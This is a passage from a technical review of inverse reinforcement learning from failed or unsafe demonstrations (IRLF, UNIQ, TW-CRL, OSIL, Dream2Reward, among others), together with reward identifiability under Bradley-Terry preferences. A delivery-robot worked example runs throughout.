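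The success weights change in small steps while the failure weights jump straight to their new values, and this difference can make the policy swing back and forth. Shiarlis and colleagues therefore start with a large λ, which keeps v close to zero, and shrink it by a fixed factor at each iteration until it reaches a set minimum. The algorithm thus learns from the successes first and brings in the failures gradually. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adapted IRLF to neural networks and also changed the influence of the failures gradually during training.

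### One update for the delivery robot

Suppose the robot's current policy delivers the parcel in 60 per cent of runs, takes eight steps on average, and breaks the vase in 30 per cent of runs. With λ = 1 and α = 1, the two updates are as follows.

| | Parcel delivered | Steps (tens) | Vase broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of successes A and B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average of failures C and D | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
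| Current policy | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Failure weights v | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Change in success weights u | +0.4 | 0 | +0.2 |

Both updates favour delivery, but only the failure update penalises broken vases. The policy breaks the vase less often than the failed runs did, so the failure weight on broken vases is negative. The policy also breaks it less often than the successful runs, half of which broke a vase, so the success update raises the weight on broken vases.

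If the success weights were zero beforehand, the combined weights are (1.0, 0.1, 0), and the reward does not depend on the vase. It still puts the four runs in the manager's order, with returns of 1.1, 1.06, 0.1 and 0.04, but it ranks A above B only because it wrongly increases with run length.

Further updates would not save the vase, because IRLF still requires the policy to match the successes' average on every feature. The closer the algorithm gets to a solution, the closer the policy gets to breaking the vase in half its runs. Only one maximum-entropy policy matches those averages, and ordinary IRL looks for the same one. If the same features describe both sets of runs, failures therefore cannot change the final policy in situations that the successes covered. They can help the algorithm reach a good policy sooner, and they can affect the reward in situations that the successes left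 out. Shiarlis and colleagues point out that giving the failures their own features would loosen this restriction, but they left that for future work.

### How well IRLF worked

The first experiments used a simulated robot that had to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. Shiarlis and colleagues wrote one reward for the successes and another for the failures, and generated each set of runs from a policy that was optimal for its reward. They scored the learned policies on both rewards, hoping for a high score on the first and a low score on the second. Both sets of runs started from five initial states, and they tested the learned policies from others.

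| Test | Successes aimed to | Failures aimed to | IRLF compared with ordinary IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | Reach the target, avoid the obstacle | Hit the obstacle | Better on the success reward, similar on the failure reward |
| Overlapping | Reach the target, avoid the obstacle | Hit the obstacle, reach the target | Better on the success reward, but reaching the target also earned failure reward |
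| Complementary | Reach the target | Hit the obstacle | Better on both |

The overlapping test matters most for real failures, which are rarely wrong in every respect. IRLF can handle this overlap because its two updates respond differently to a feature that successes and failures share. As the policy approaches the successes on that feature, it also approaches the failures, which shrinks the failure weight. The failures then continue to influence only the features where the two sets differ.

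In the complementary test, the successes contained no information about whether to avoid the obstacle, but IRLF still avoided it better than the successful runs had. In the contrasting test, the successes did contain this information, but ordinary IRL learned a reward that was flat around the obstacle, while IRLF learned one that dipped there. IRLF kept its advantage when the researchers repeated this test with successes from up to 2,000 starting states and failures from only five, so failures were still useful when successes were plentiful.

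A second simulation, with 512 states, involved cleaning, painting and joining two parts in a factory. The agent that produced the failed runs valued a clean first part even more than the good agent did, but its reward heavily penalized joining the parts. IRLF again scored higher than ordinary IRL on the success reward, nearly matching the original policy, and lower on the failure reward.

The third experiment used data from a telepresence robot, a remote-controlled machine that lets its driver attend a conversation from elsewhere. An expert drove it towards people in 47 runs, steering politely around anyone in the way. For safety, the researchers recorded the 59 failed runs in a simulator, where a driver deliberately ran into people, followed them, or stood too close.

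Nobody knew the true reward behind these runs, so the learned reward couldn't be checked against it. Shiarlis and colleagues instead used ordinary IRL to fit one reward to the successes and one to the failures, and treated both as the ground truth. They then generated new runs from these rewards and tested whether IRLF could learn from those runs. IRLF did substantially better than ordinary IRL on the success reward and about equally well on the failure reward.

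The experiment on "real-robot data" is weaker evidence than that phrase suggests. IRLF learned from runs of maximum-entropy policies, which behave exactly as it assumes, and the "true" rewards were weighted sums of the features it was given. The experiment shows that IRLF can handle a large problem, with 837,808 states and 1,401 features, but not that it can recover what a human driver wanted.

### Learning from bad runs alone

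IRLF needs successes to show which direction is better, because being different from the failures is a poor goal on its own. In the example, the failed runs C and D average (0, 0.7, 0.5). Run A's squared distance from that average is about 1.3, while the squared distance for the 50-step run in which the robot only wandered the hallway is about 18.7. Wandering would therefore score much better than run A if the only goal were to differ from the failures.

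One remedy is to assume that the person who failed was at least close. Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Donut as I do*, had robots learn movements directly from people's failed attempts at a task, without inferring a reward. Their longer article, *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2012), explains the method. At each position of the arm, the robot fits a bell curve to the speeds that people used, then replaces it with a "donut" distribution, made by doubling a wide bell curve and subtracting a narrower one. The result is low in the middle, where the failed attempts were, and high on either side. The donut is wider where people's attempts varied more, so the robot explores further from them there and stays close where they agreed.

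Each robot started from two failed human attempts and kept trying until it succeeded. It learned to flip a foam block onto its end in an average of 4.2 tries, and to launch a ball into a basket with a catapult in an average of 6.7 tries. In both tasks, the robot moved only one joint.

The method did badly when Grollman and Billard extended it to tasks with more parameters. In one simulated task with a single correct setting, a version that avoided one person's failed attempts needed 274,418 tries on average, compared with 13,000 for a version that searched around the same attempts without avoiding them. Searching near the person's last attempt worked best overall. Grollman and Billard explain that a cluster of failed attempts is ambiguous, because the person may have thought success was close by or may already have ruled the area out.

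*Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) avoids this ambiguity by giving the agent its own reward. The agent maximises that reward while trying to visit states that a bad demonstrator does not. This works as a method of control, but it needs a reward written in advance, which is what IRL is supposed to find.

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2025), in *No Experts, No Problem*, do without both a reward and labelled successes. Their data consist of runs labelled as bad and a larger set of unlabelled runs of mixed quality. An earlier preprint on the same approach, Hoang, Mai and Varakantham's *UNIQ* (2024), describes the method and its results in detail. It chooses a policy π and a reward r together to minimise:

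E_bad[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) + ψ(r)

The first two terms are the average reward of the bad runs and that of the policy. The last term penalises extreme rewards, since the method could otherwise widen the gap between the two averages forever by scaling up every reward. In ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, the algorithm picks a reward that makes the expert score higher than the policy, then improves the policy to close the gap. Here it picks both the reward and the policy to make the bad runs score lower than the policy. Hoang and colleagues prove that this amounts to maximising a statistical distance between the policy's behaviour and the bad behaviour, with a bonus for randomness.

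UNIQ first trains two classifier-like networks to estimate how much more common each action is in the bad runs than in the unlabelled ones. It uses these estimates to learn a Q-function, which gives the long-term value of each action in each state and from which the reward can be calculated. Finally, it trains a policy to copy the unlabelled runs, giving more weight to actions with high values. This keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

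Examples of good behaviour therefore have to come from the unlabelled runs. In the main experiments, the researchers generated some of these with a policy trained to be safe, so "no experts" means only that nobody had labelled the expert runs. The bad runs came from a policy trained to do the task without regard for safety. They are more like the robot's run B, which completes the job but breaks the vase, than like C or D.

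The table shows results for four simulated tasks in which the unlabelled data contained 400 safe runs and 1,600 unsafe ones. A robot (a simple point or a car) had to reach goals or press buttons. The return measures task success, and the cost measures safety violations. SafeDICE is an earlier method that gives the bad runs negative weight and imitates the resulting mixture.

| Task | Copying all unlabelled runs: return / cost | SafeDICE: return / cost | UNIQ: return / cost |
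|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goals | 27.1 / 48.8 | 27.0 / 46.8 | 23.4 / 27.1 |
| Car, goals | 34.1 / 52.0 | 33.5 / 50.5 | 27.9 / 31.0 |
| Point, buttons | 29.2 / 118.7 | 28.8 / 114.6 | 10.3 / 19.1 |
| Car, buttons | 21.0 / 191.4 | 21.4 / 198.1 | 5.1 / 65.8 |

UNIQ had the lowest cost on every task, and also in two other sets of experiments with different numbers of safe runs. Avoiding unsafe behavior reduced its return by less than a fifth on the goal tasks, but by about two-thirds or more on the button tasks. Hoang and colleagues explain that the unsafe runs earned much higher returns on the button tasks, so a policy that avoided the unsafe actions had no high-return options left. UNIQ learned to avoid what the unsafe runs did, including the actions that pressed the buttons.

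The number of bad runs matters less if there are also expert runs. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) reports that a method that learns from both performs well with a single bad run.

### When failures mislead

All of these methods depend on correct labels, and one wrong label can badly distort the learned reward when the data set is small. Suppose the manager relies on a camera that misses the delivery in run A, and labels A a failure. The only remaining success is run B, in which the robot broke the vase. With the same policy as before, the success update raises the weight on broken vases by 0.7 instead of 0.2, while the failure weight on vases changes from −0.2 to −0.03. If the success weights started at zero, the combined weights are about (0.67, −0.2, 0.67), so the robot would gain as much from breaking the vase as from delivering the parcel.

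A simple way to learn from bad and unlabelled runs is to pair them and always rank the bad run lower. Methods that do this knowingly accept some wrong labels, because many unlabelled runs may be just as bad. In the experiments in the table, four out of five unlabelled runs were unsafe, and Hoang and colleagues blame pairs in which both runs were bad for the poor results of a preference-based method they tested.

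*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) reduces labelling errors by comparing groups of runs. If a fraction p of the unlabelled runs are good, a random group of K runs contains at least one good run with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. When one run in five is good, this probability is 20 per cent for a single run and 89 per cent for a group of ten. If the bad runs are all about equally bad, a single good run makes the unlabelled group better on average than a group of bad runs. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) went back to comparing individual runs. The paper acknowledges that some of the labels are wrong but reports that this did not hurt performance, probably because the unlabelled runs were safer on average. Neither argument helps if the errors are systematic, for example if the camera missed every delivery made by the long route.

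Random failures can distort IRLF's estimate of the reward even when every label is correct. Suppose the robot's gripper slips at random in half of all runs, whatever the robot does. The runs labelled as successes would have a delivery rate of 100 per cent, which no policy can match, so IRLF would keep raising the weight on delivery at every iteration. Learning from comparisons avoids this problem because it requires no assumption about what the robot could have done.

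A failed run may still contain a good plan. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulated an expert crossing a frozen lake full of holes. The expert followed the shortest path without allowing for slippery ice, and never reached the other side. A learner that started from the expert's route but could depart from it got across in 98.5 per cent of its attempts, compared with 28 per cent for the best of three other methods of learning from an expert. The learner received a reward for reaching the goal, so it could find out where the route went wrong. A method that only avoided the expert's behaviour would have rejected a route that was mostly sound. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own work, noting that a bad run can contain good actions and that extracting them is a separate problem.

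When people stage failures, they choose what goes wrong, and their choices can make the good parts of a run look bad. Suppose the manager has no successful runs and stages some failures by having the robot deliver the parcel straight through the vase, as in run B. The failures now average (1, 0.6, 1), and with the same policy as before, the failure weights are (−0.4, 0.2, −0.7). The penalty for the vase is right, but the reward also penalises delivery, because the robot delivered the parcel in every staged failure and the policy doesn't always do so. Run A gets a return of −0.2 and run C gets 0.2, so a dropped parcel scores higher than a perfect delivery. With successes in the data, later updates would correct this, as in the overlapping test.

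Staged failures also leave out mistakes that nobody thought to stage. Shiarlis and colleagues used learner drivers as their motivating example, but none of their experiments included a learner's mistakes. Their failed runs came from policies optimized for a bad reward, or from a driver trying to be rude. A learner driver stalls at junctions and misjudges gaps while trying to drive well, and those runs would look much more like successes than the staged failures do. Before relying on a reward learned from staged failures, an investigator could use it to score a few genuine ones. In the example, scoring a single dropped parcel would have exposed the mistake.

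## Locating the fault inside a failed run

Run C lasted ten steps and ended without a delivery. Suppose its first nine steps were the same as those of run A, the best run in the set, and the robot dropped the parcel on the tenth. The label "failed" is true of the whole run, but the first nine steps were as good as run A's.

The harm this does depends on how the investigator uses the label. A simple approach gives every state in a successful run a target of +1 and every state in a failed run a target of −1, then fits a reward to these targets by least squares. In the twenty runs from the robot with the weak gripper, A appears twice and C eight times. If B and D took a different route, the average target for each of the nine shared states is (2 − 8)/10 = −0.6, so the fitted reward penalises the robot for carrying the parcel towards the right door.

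Comparing whole runs with the Bradley-Terry loss avoids this mistake. The nine shared steps cancel out, so comparing A with C changes the reward only at the tenth step. But real runs rarely overlap this much. If C had gone along the other side of the hallway, it would share no states with A, and the loss would lower the reward of all ten of its states by the same amount. T-REX's segments have a similar problem, since each one gets the rank of the run it came from.

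### Blaming the last steps

*Time-Weighted Contrastive Reward Learning* (TW-CRL; Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts most of the blame for a failed run on its end. The argument is based on *trap states*, which are states short of the goal from which every action leads to another trap state. For example, a robot arm that pushes an object off the table is in a trap if it can't pick the object up again. The environment gives no penalty for entering a trap, so an agent can fall into the same one repeatedly. The paper also uses the term more loosely, for states that only a good policy can escape.

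TW-CRL assumes that a failed run starts outside a trap and ends inside one. Since nothing leaves a trap, the probability of being in one can only rise during the run. Li and colleagues turn this into a weight for step t of a run with T steps:

w(t) = 1 − (1 − f(t))ᵗ, where f(t) = (exp(αt) − 1) / (exp(αT) − 1)

Here f(t) is the chance that an agent outside a trap falls into one at step t. It rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and α controls how late it rises. The researchers chose an exponential curve because it suited their test environments best. They use the same weights for successful runs, with the goal in place of the trap. Each state in a successful run gets a target of +w(t), each state in a failed run gets −w(t), and a neural network learns to predict these targets by least squares.

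The table shows the effect on run C when α is 0.5, using the same twenty runs as before.

| Step of run C | Weight w(t) | Fitted reward with equal weights | Fitted reward with time weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | −0.6 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.16 | −0.6 | −0.10 |
| 6 | 0.56 | −0.6 | −0.34 |
| 8 | 0.97 | −0.6 | −0.58 |
| 9 | 1.00 | −0.6 | −0.60 |
| 10 (parcel dropped) | 1.00 | −1 | −1 |

The early steps avoid most of the penalty, but steps 8 and 9 are penalised almost as heavily as before. A larger α would help a little. More successes would help more, and TW-CRL is designed to collect them. It starts with only successful demonstrations, trains an agent on the learned reward, adds the agent's own successes and failures to the data, and repeats. As the agent improves, sound states should appear in more successful runs, which should raise their average target.

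Small weights on early steps also leave the agent free to choose its own route. In one maze, all 35 demonstrations followed the same path, but the learned reward let the agent explore a shortcut.

Li and colleagues compared TW-CRL with six other methods on eight simulated tasks. Four of the six infer a reward from successful demonstrations: maximum-entropy IRL, MERIT, GAIL, and AIRL. The last two train a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. ICRL can use suboptimal demonstrations, and SASR adjusts its rewards according to past successes and failures. The table gives average final returns over five training runs.

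| Task | TW-CRL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| U-Maze | 273.1 | 208.2 (AIRL) |
| TrapMaze-v1 | 253.1 | 196.3 (SASR) |
| TrapMaze-v2 | 201.3 | 113.9 (GAIL) |
| Mountain car | 94.2 | 94.0 (SASR) |
| Humanoid standing up | 144.7 | 135.4 (MERIT) |
| Ant | 24.3 | 18.7 (AIRL) |
| Robot arm, reaching | −5.98 | −5.97 (maximum-entropy IRL) |
| Robot arm, pushing | −34.9 | −76.1 (MERIT) |

The largest gains came in the mazes and the pushing task, where an agent can get stuck. The comparison leaves out IRLF and all the ranking methods, so it does not show whether time weights improve on older ways of using failures.

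The researchers' tests of individual parts of their method are more informative. When they replaced the time weights with constant targets of +1 and −1, agents in both trap mazes learned more slowly and finished with lower returns. Leaving out either the failures or the successes also slowed learning and slightly lowered the final return, with a larger effect in the harder maze. Even without failures, the method did better than an agent with no demonstrations.

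When a task has no clear goal state, Li and colleagues count a run as a success if its total return reaches a chosen threshold. The investigator then needs to know the true return of every run, which is normally unavailable in IRL.

### Looking for the wrong decision

A run can go wrong long before it ends. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) describes CHALIDE, a method that looks for the point where this happens. It first groups stretches of behaviour into strategies. A failed run often follows a recognisable strategy for most of its length and departs from it in one place. CHALIDE uses a change in the run's strategy assignments to detect the departure, and trains the policy to avoid the behaviour only there. The sound stretches can still serve as examples. In run C, nine steps of "carry the parcel down the hallway" would count as sound.

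Islam outlines CHALIDE in a review of earlier work, but the dissertation's experiments are on other methods. It is therefore unknown how reliably CHALIDE finds the right point.

The closest method with results is CCHAL (Critical Contrast Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning). It builds on HALIDE, which *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Evolving Rewards* (2026) introduced for students using a tutoring program. HALIDE gives each student's whole run a single weight, based on how much the student learned. Islam reports scores for how well such methods predicted later students' choices, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding weaker students' runs without weights lowered the score from 0.803 to 0.769, while adding them with weights raised it from 0.813 to 0.827. Scores varied more than this between semesters, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

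CCHAL divides a run's weight among its decisions using two scores. The first, for credit, is a hidden score for each step. CCHAL assumes that a run's quality is the average of its steps' scores, and that similar actions in similar states have similar scores. Fitting the scores to all the runs at once then separates the steps. The robot's walk down the hallway gets a middling score because it occurs in good and bad runs, while gripping nothing at the door gets a low score because it occurs only in bad ones.

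The second score measures how critical a decision is. For each state, CCHAL finds the 15 most similar states in successful runs and the 15 most similar in failed runs, then compares the actions that followed. If the actions are alike in both groups, the score is 0. In the medical data, CCHAL makes this comparison separately for patients who were at risk before treatment and patients who were not, because otherwise a difference between patients could be mistaken for a difference between treatments.

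CCHAL learns its policy from the successful runs alone. It uses failed runs to learn the reward, comparing them with successes in a Bradley-Terry model that weights each step by its credit score and by how typical the action was of its own group. As Islam writes the formula, training lowers the reward of a failed run most at the steps with the highest weight. Because good steps get more credit than bad ones, training can lower the reward of sound steps more than that of the fatal one. For example, if a sound step has a credit score of 0.6 and the fatal one 0.2, training pushes the sound step's reward down three times as hard, unless the fatal action is much more typical of failures.

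Islam tested CCHAL on the tutoring data and on records from three hospital data sets of treatment for septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The task was to predict clinicians' or students' decisions in held-out runs. The strongest earlier method in the comparison was THEMES, which lets the reward change during a run. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the rates of missed and mistaken predictions.

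| Data | CCHAL | THEMES |
|---|---|---|
| Christiana Care | 0.675 | 0.668 |
| Mayo Clinic | 0.861 | 0.838 |
| MIMIC-III | 0.935 | 0.936 |
| Tutoring program | 0.767 | 0.755 |

These are small gains in imitation. Nobody had marked which decisions caused the failures, so a model could predict the next decision well and still pick out the wrong one as the cause.

### Finding unsafe steps

Like UNIQ, OSIL (by Burnwal and colleagues) starts from a few runs that finish the job unsafely and many unlabelled runs that also finish it but vary in how safe they are.

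OSIL learns a cost between 0 and 1 for each action in each state. It sums these costs over a run, discounting later steps, and uses the Bradley-Terry model to make the total higher for bad runs than for unlabelled ones. Training raises the cost of every step in a bad run and lowers it for every step in an unlabelled run. These changes roughly cancel out for steps that are equally common in both, so high costs remain on the steps peculiar to bad runs.

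A second loss encourages steps from the same short piece of a run to have similar internal representations. This makes the cost easier to learn from few examples, but it can raise the estimated cost of the steps around the moment the vase breaks. Finally, OSIL trains a policy to copy the unlabelled runs while keeping its expected cost low.

On six simulated tasks, OSIL was about as safe as a policy trained with the true rewards and costs, and kept its return high. Burnwal and colleagues report an advantage of nearly 2.8 times over the best competing method. Removing the second loss made the policies less safe without improving their returns. OSIL also depends on having enough bad runs. Its performance on a navigation task gradually declined when the researchers reduced them from 50 to 5, although it stayed ahead of the other methods.

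They also report that the learned cost recovered the simulator's true cost in most of the environments. This is the most direct evidence from any of these methods that labels for whole runs can reveal which steps were at fault. The conditions were favourable, though, because the bad runs broke several constraints by a large margin. A run whose only fault was a single dropped parcel would provide much less evidence of where it went wrong.

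### Doing without failures

An investigator could also learn what success looks like at each moment and penalise departures from it. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, do this for robot arms, using only recordings of successful or apparently successful behaviour. Their model sees the last few camera frames and a description of the task, and predicts how the scene should change over the next half second. It represents both the predicted change and the actual one as arrows in an abstract space of image features, then compares them:

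score = direction × size − 0.3 × (1 − size)

"Direction" is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, and "size" is the length of the shorter arrow divided by the length of the longer. A perfect match scores 1. A movement in the right direction but half as far scores 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35, standing still scores about −0.3, and an equally large movement in the opposite direction scores −1.

This approach needs no label for run C. The first nine steps should match the model's predictions, and the score should drop when the parcel falls. If the robot recovers, the score can rise again, as it did in one of Zhang and colleagues' examples after a gripper missed its first grasp. Rewards based on progress, by contrast, often stay high after a late mistake because the task still looks nearly finished.

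Zhang and colleagues used failures only for testing. They scored 234 successful and 166 failed runs of a real robot on four tasks. A randomly chosen success had a higher average score than a randomly chosen failure about 95 per cent of the time. The figure was 93 per cent for ROBOMETER, a reward model that also learns from comparisons between runs, and 41 per cent for Robo-Dopamine, which estimates progress.

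These figures show that a model can recognise many failures without training on any. But 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, whereas every failure came from a trained policy. Some of the separation could therefore come from differences in how people and the policy move the robot.

The team also trained agents from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave in simulation. Agents trained on Dream2Reward succeeded almost every time, while those trained on Robo-Dopamine learned neither task. The researchers did not rerun ROBOMETER, the stronger of the two competing methods on the earlier test.

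The researchers did not train a version of Dream2Reward that included failures, so none of this shows that failures are useless when they are available. TW-CRL's maze tests come closer to showing whether failures are useful, and in those tests they helped. Dream2Reward also relies on very large collections of human and robot recordings. Where these did not record the outcome, Zhang and colleagues treated demonstrations as successes, which again assumes a competent demonstrator.

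A more basic limit is that the score measures how unusual a step is, which may have little to do with how bad it is. Runs A and B both delivered the parcel, so a model trained on both would learn that breaking the vase is a normal part of a delivery. Correcting this would require a judge's ranking or a label on run B.

### A mistake early in the run

Suppose the parcel slips out of the gripper at step 3 of another failed run, while the robot is doing the same thing it did in run A. The robot rolls on, turns back at step 8 to look for the parcel, and is still searching when the run ends at step 10. The table applies each method's rule to this run.

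| Method | Where it assumes the fault lies | Steps it singles out |
|---|---|---|
| One label for the whole run | Everywhere | All ten equally |
| TW-CRL | Near the end | 8 to 10 |
| CHALIDE | Where the run departs from a known strategy | Probably 8 |
| CCHAL's criticality score | Where successful and failed runs choose different actions | 8 |
| OSIL | In steps that are peculiar to bad runs | 4 to 10 |
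| Dream2Reward | Where the scene changes in an unexpected way | 3, and probably 8 |

Three of the methods single out step 8, when the robot sensibly turned back. An agent trained on TW-CRL's reward might still learn to grip more firmly, since reinforcement learning takes later penalties into account when it evaluates earlier actions. But an investigator who reads the reward as a list of what the judge dislikes would draw the wrong conclusion, because turning back has a large penalty and dropping the parcel has almost none.

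Dream2Reward does well here if the camera captures the parcel falling, but it could give low scores to every step of a safe delivery by an unfamiliar route. OSIL is vulnerable to coincidence. If every run that broke the vase also began with a harmless left turn, and few other runs did, OSIL would assign a high cost to the left turn.

The definition of a trap state suggests a more direct check for an investigator with a simulator, who could restart the robot from each step in turn under a policy known to be good and see when deliveries stop. Here the robot could still deliver from the start of step 3 but not from the start of step 4. Repeating step 3 many times would then show how often the grip fails even when the robot chooses the right action. If that is what happened, no decision in the run is to blame.

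## Different rewards that fit the same comparisons

The manager's weights of (3, −1, −1) and the weights from one step of fitting, (2, 0.7, −1), both fit the ranking of the robot's four runs, although the second set wrongly favours longer runs. More comparisons help only if the judge would answer them differently under the two rewards. A reward is *identifiable* from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would rule out every other reward, except those that are equivalent for the investigator's purpose.

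In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which changes to a reward would leave each of several kinds of data exactly the same. No investigator could detect those changes from that data, however many runs the judge compared.

### Recovering returns from choice frequencies

Suppose the manager judges every pair many times and follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The table shows how often the manager would prefer the better run under each set of weights.

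| Preference | Weights (3, −1, −1) | Weights (2, 0.7, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 78% |
| A over C | 95% | 88% |
| A over D | 97% | 97% |
| B over C | 92% | 67% |
| B over D | 94% | 89% |
| C over D | 60% | 81% |

Every figure is above 50 per cent, so both columns give the same ranking. The frequencies differ most for B and C. About 18 judgements of that pair would typically favour the true weights by 20 to 1, while judgements of A and D would provide almost no evidence either way.

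The investigator can also turn the frequencies into returns. If the manager prefers run i to run j with probability p, the Bradley-Terry formula rearranges to:

Rᵢ − Rⱼ = ln(p / (1 − p))

In the first column, A's return is therefore 0.6 higher than B's, B's is 2.4 higher than C's, and C's is 0.4 higher than D's. Setting D's return to 0 gives A, B, C and D returns of 3.4, 2.8, 0.4 and 0, each 1.4 higher than the manager's own. The frequencies cannot determine this constant, because it cancels out of every difference. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that the constant does not matter for choosing a policy, since adding the same amount to every return leaves the best policy unchanged.

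Here the investigator can also recover the weights. A and C differ only in delivery, so the delivery weight is 3. The other two differences give 0.4w₂ − w₃ = 0.6 and 0.6w₂ − w₃ = 0.4, so the weights on steps and on the vase are both −1. If the investigator does not know how noisy the manager's judgments are, the overall scale of the weights cannot be determined. A manager with half the weights and half the noise would give the same answers, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes for IRL in general. This ambiguity is also harmless, because halving every weight does not change which policy is best.

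### One return, many rewards

The calculation worked because the investigator had assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three features. Without that assumption, two rewards can match on every run's total return but divide it differently among the steps. For example, one reward could deduct 1 when the vase breaks, and another could deduct 1 at the end of any run in which the vase broke.

*Potential shaping* is the general form of this change. It assigns a number Φ to each state and adjusts the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

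R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 1 for the robot, and Φ is 0 once the run has ended. When we add up the rewards, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, so the return changes only by −Φ(start). In the vase example, Φ is 1 whenever the vase is broken.

Now let Φ be 1 while the robot holds the parcel, as it does at the start of every run. The original reward gives 3 for a delivery and 0 for a drop. The new one gives 2 for a delivery and −1 for dropping the parcel or ending the run still holding it. Every return falls by 1, so we cannot tell from comparisons of whole runs whether the manager only rewards deliveries or also punishes drops.

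Skalse and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry frequencies for whole runs leave exactly two kinds of change undetected: potential shaping where Φ has the same value in every starting state, and any change to the reward for steps the agent could never reach. Exact scores for every run would additionally reveal only the constant that such shaping adds to every score. They would not determine how the reward is divided among the steps, which is one reason methods for locating a fault inside a failed run need extra assumptions.

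Comparing parts of runs removes this ambiguity in principle. If the judge compares fragments of every length, including zero, Bradley-Terry frequencies determine the reward for every step. The proof uses a comparison between a single step and an empty fragment. The empty fragment has a return of 0, so the log-odds of preferring the step give its reward. But it is hard to see how one could ask a manager to compare a dropped parcel with an empty fragment.

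Practical methods usually compare segments of equal length, so, like T-REX, they cannot detect a constant added to every step's reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the example of an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If 2 is added to every step's reward, the agent gains 1 point per step instead, so its best policy is to avoid the goal forever. The frequencies in the table determine the robot's weight on steps only because the runs have different lengths.

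### What a bare ranking leaves open

A noise-free ranking shows the order of the returns but not the gaps between them, because a perfect judge would answer the same way whether a gap was 0.1 or 10. An investigator learns more from a judge who makes errors of a known kind, such as erring more often when the gap is small. The manager is less consistent about A and B than about B and C because the returns of A and B are closer together.

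Which changes to the reward preserve the order depends on the environment. For comparisons of fragments, Skalse and colleagues prove two limits:

- Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes the order, and neither does changing the reward for an impossible step.
- Apart from changes to impossible steps, any undetected change must keep single steps in the same order and keep rewards of zero at zero.

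Some environments reach each limit. Suppose two actions are always available, with rewards of 1 and 1.9, and the discount factor is 0.9. Taking the second action once is as good as taking the first twice, since 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. This tie fixes the ratio between the rewards, leaving only their scale undetermined. If instead the first step has a positive reward and all later steps have zero reward, any positive value for that first reward gives the same ranking.

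No one knows exactly which changes to a reward leave noise-free comparisons of whole runs the same. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant always does, and so does either of the two kinds of change that don't affect Bradley-Terry frequencies. In at least some environments, other changes do too.

The sizes of the gaps between runs, which a ranking leaves out, matter when the robot has to take a risk. Suppose one route always produces run B, and another produces A or C with equal probability. Under the manager's weights, the first route is worth 1.4 and the second 0.5. Under (2, 0.7, −1), the first is worth 1.42 and the second 1.7. The two rewards give the same ranking of all four runs but different best routes. A judge who could compare such gambles would supply the missing information, even if the judge's answers had no noise. Skalse and colleagues show that these comparisons would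 leave undetermined only the reward's scale and whatever Bradley-Terry frequencies also leave undetermined.

A similar problem arises in training language models, where one strategy may have to serve many kinds of query. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, give an example in which one strategy is never the best answer to any single query but has the highest total value, so a method that counts rankings does not select it. They prove that for any pretrained model and any method of training on noise-free comparisons, there is an objective for which the trained model's value falls short of the best achievable by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) similarly proves that no method restricted to such comparisons can always choose the most preferred model. These are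 worst-case results, so they do not show how badly a trained model would do on a typical objective.

### When the noise model is wrong

Choice frequencies reveal the reward gaps between runs only if the judge's errors follow the assumed formula. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the precise form of the noise.

Suppose the manager gets one comparison in ten wrong, however large the gap. All six frequencies are then 90 per cent, and fitting the Bradley-Terry model to them gives steps a weight of exactly zero, so the inferred reward omits the manager's dislike of slow deliveries. A careful investigator could notice the problem, because log-odds add under the Bradley-Terry model. If the manager prefers A to B and B to C 90 per cent of the time each, the model predicts a preference for A over C of nearly 99 per cent, but the observed frequency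 is still 90 per cent.

Other errors would pass that check. A manager with the true weights might exaggerate the gap between the two failures, C and D, and underestimate the gap between B and C. If these distortions were the right size, the manager would produce the second column of the table exactly. The log-odds would add up, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the manager likes long runs. Repeating the same comparisons would make the wrong answer look more certain. Adding a new run, such as the 20-step delivery proposed earlier, would reveal the mistake.

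*Sign-SZPO* (2025) warns that a wrong noise formula can noticeably reduce the trained agent's performance, and proposes a method that does not need the formula. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead assumes the preferences are noise-free and describes a linear program that finds a reward consistent with them. This avoids relying on a particular noise formula, but loses the information about reward gaps that a correct formula would provide.

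### What behaviour reveals

An optimal agent's behaviour shows which actions are best in each state, but not how much worse the others are. For example, an agent that always chooses run A could have weights of (0.5, 0, −1), which make A the best run but put C above B. The manager's ranking rules those weights out. Identifying the best actions from behaviour also requires assuming that the agent takes each optimal action at least some of the time, because otherwise the all-zero reward fits again.

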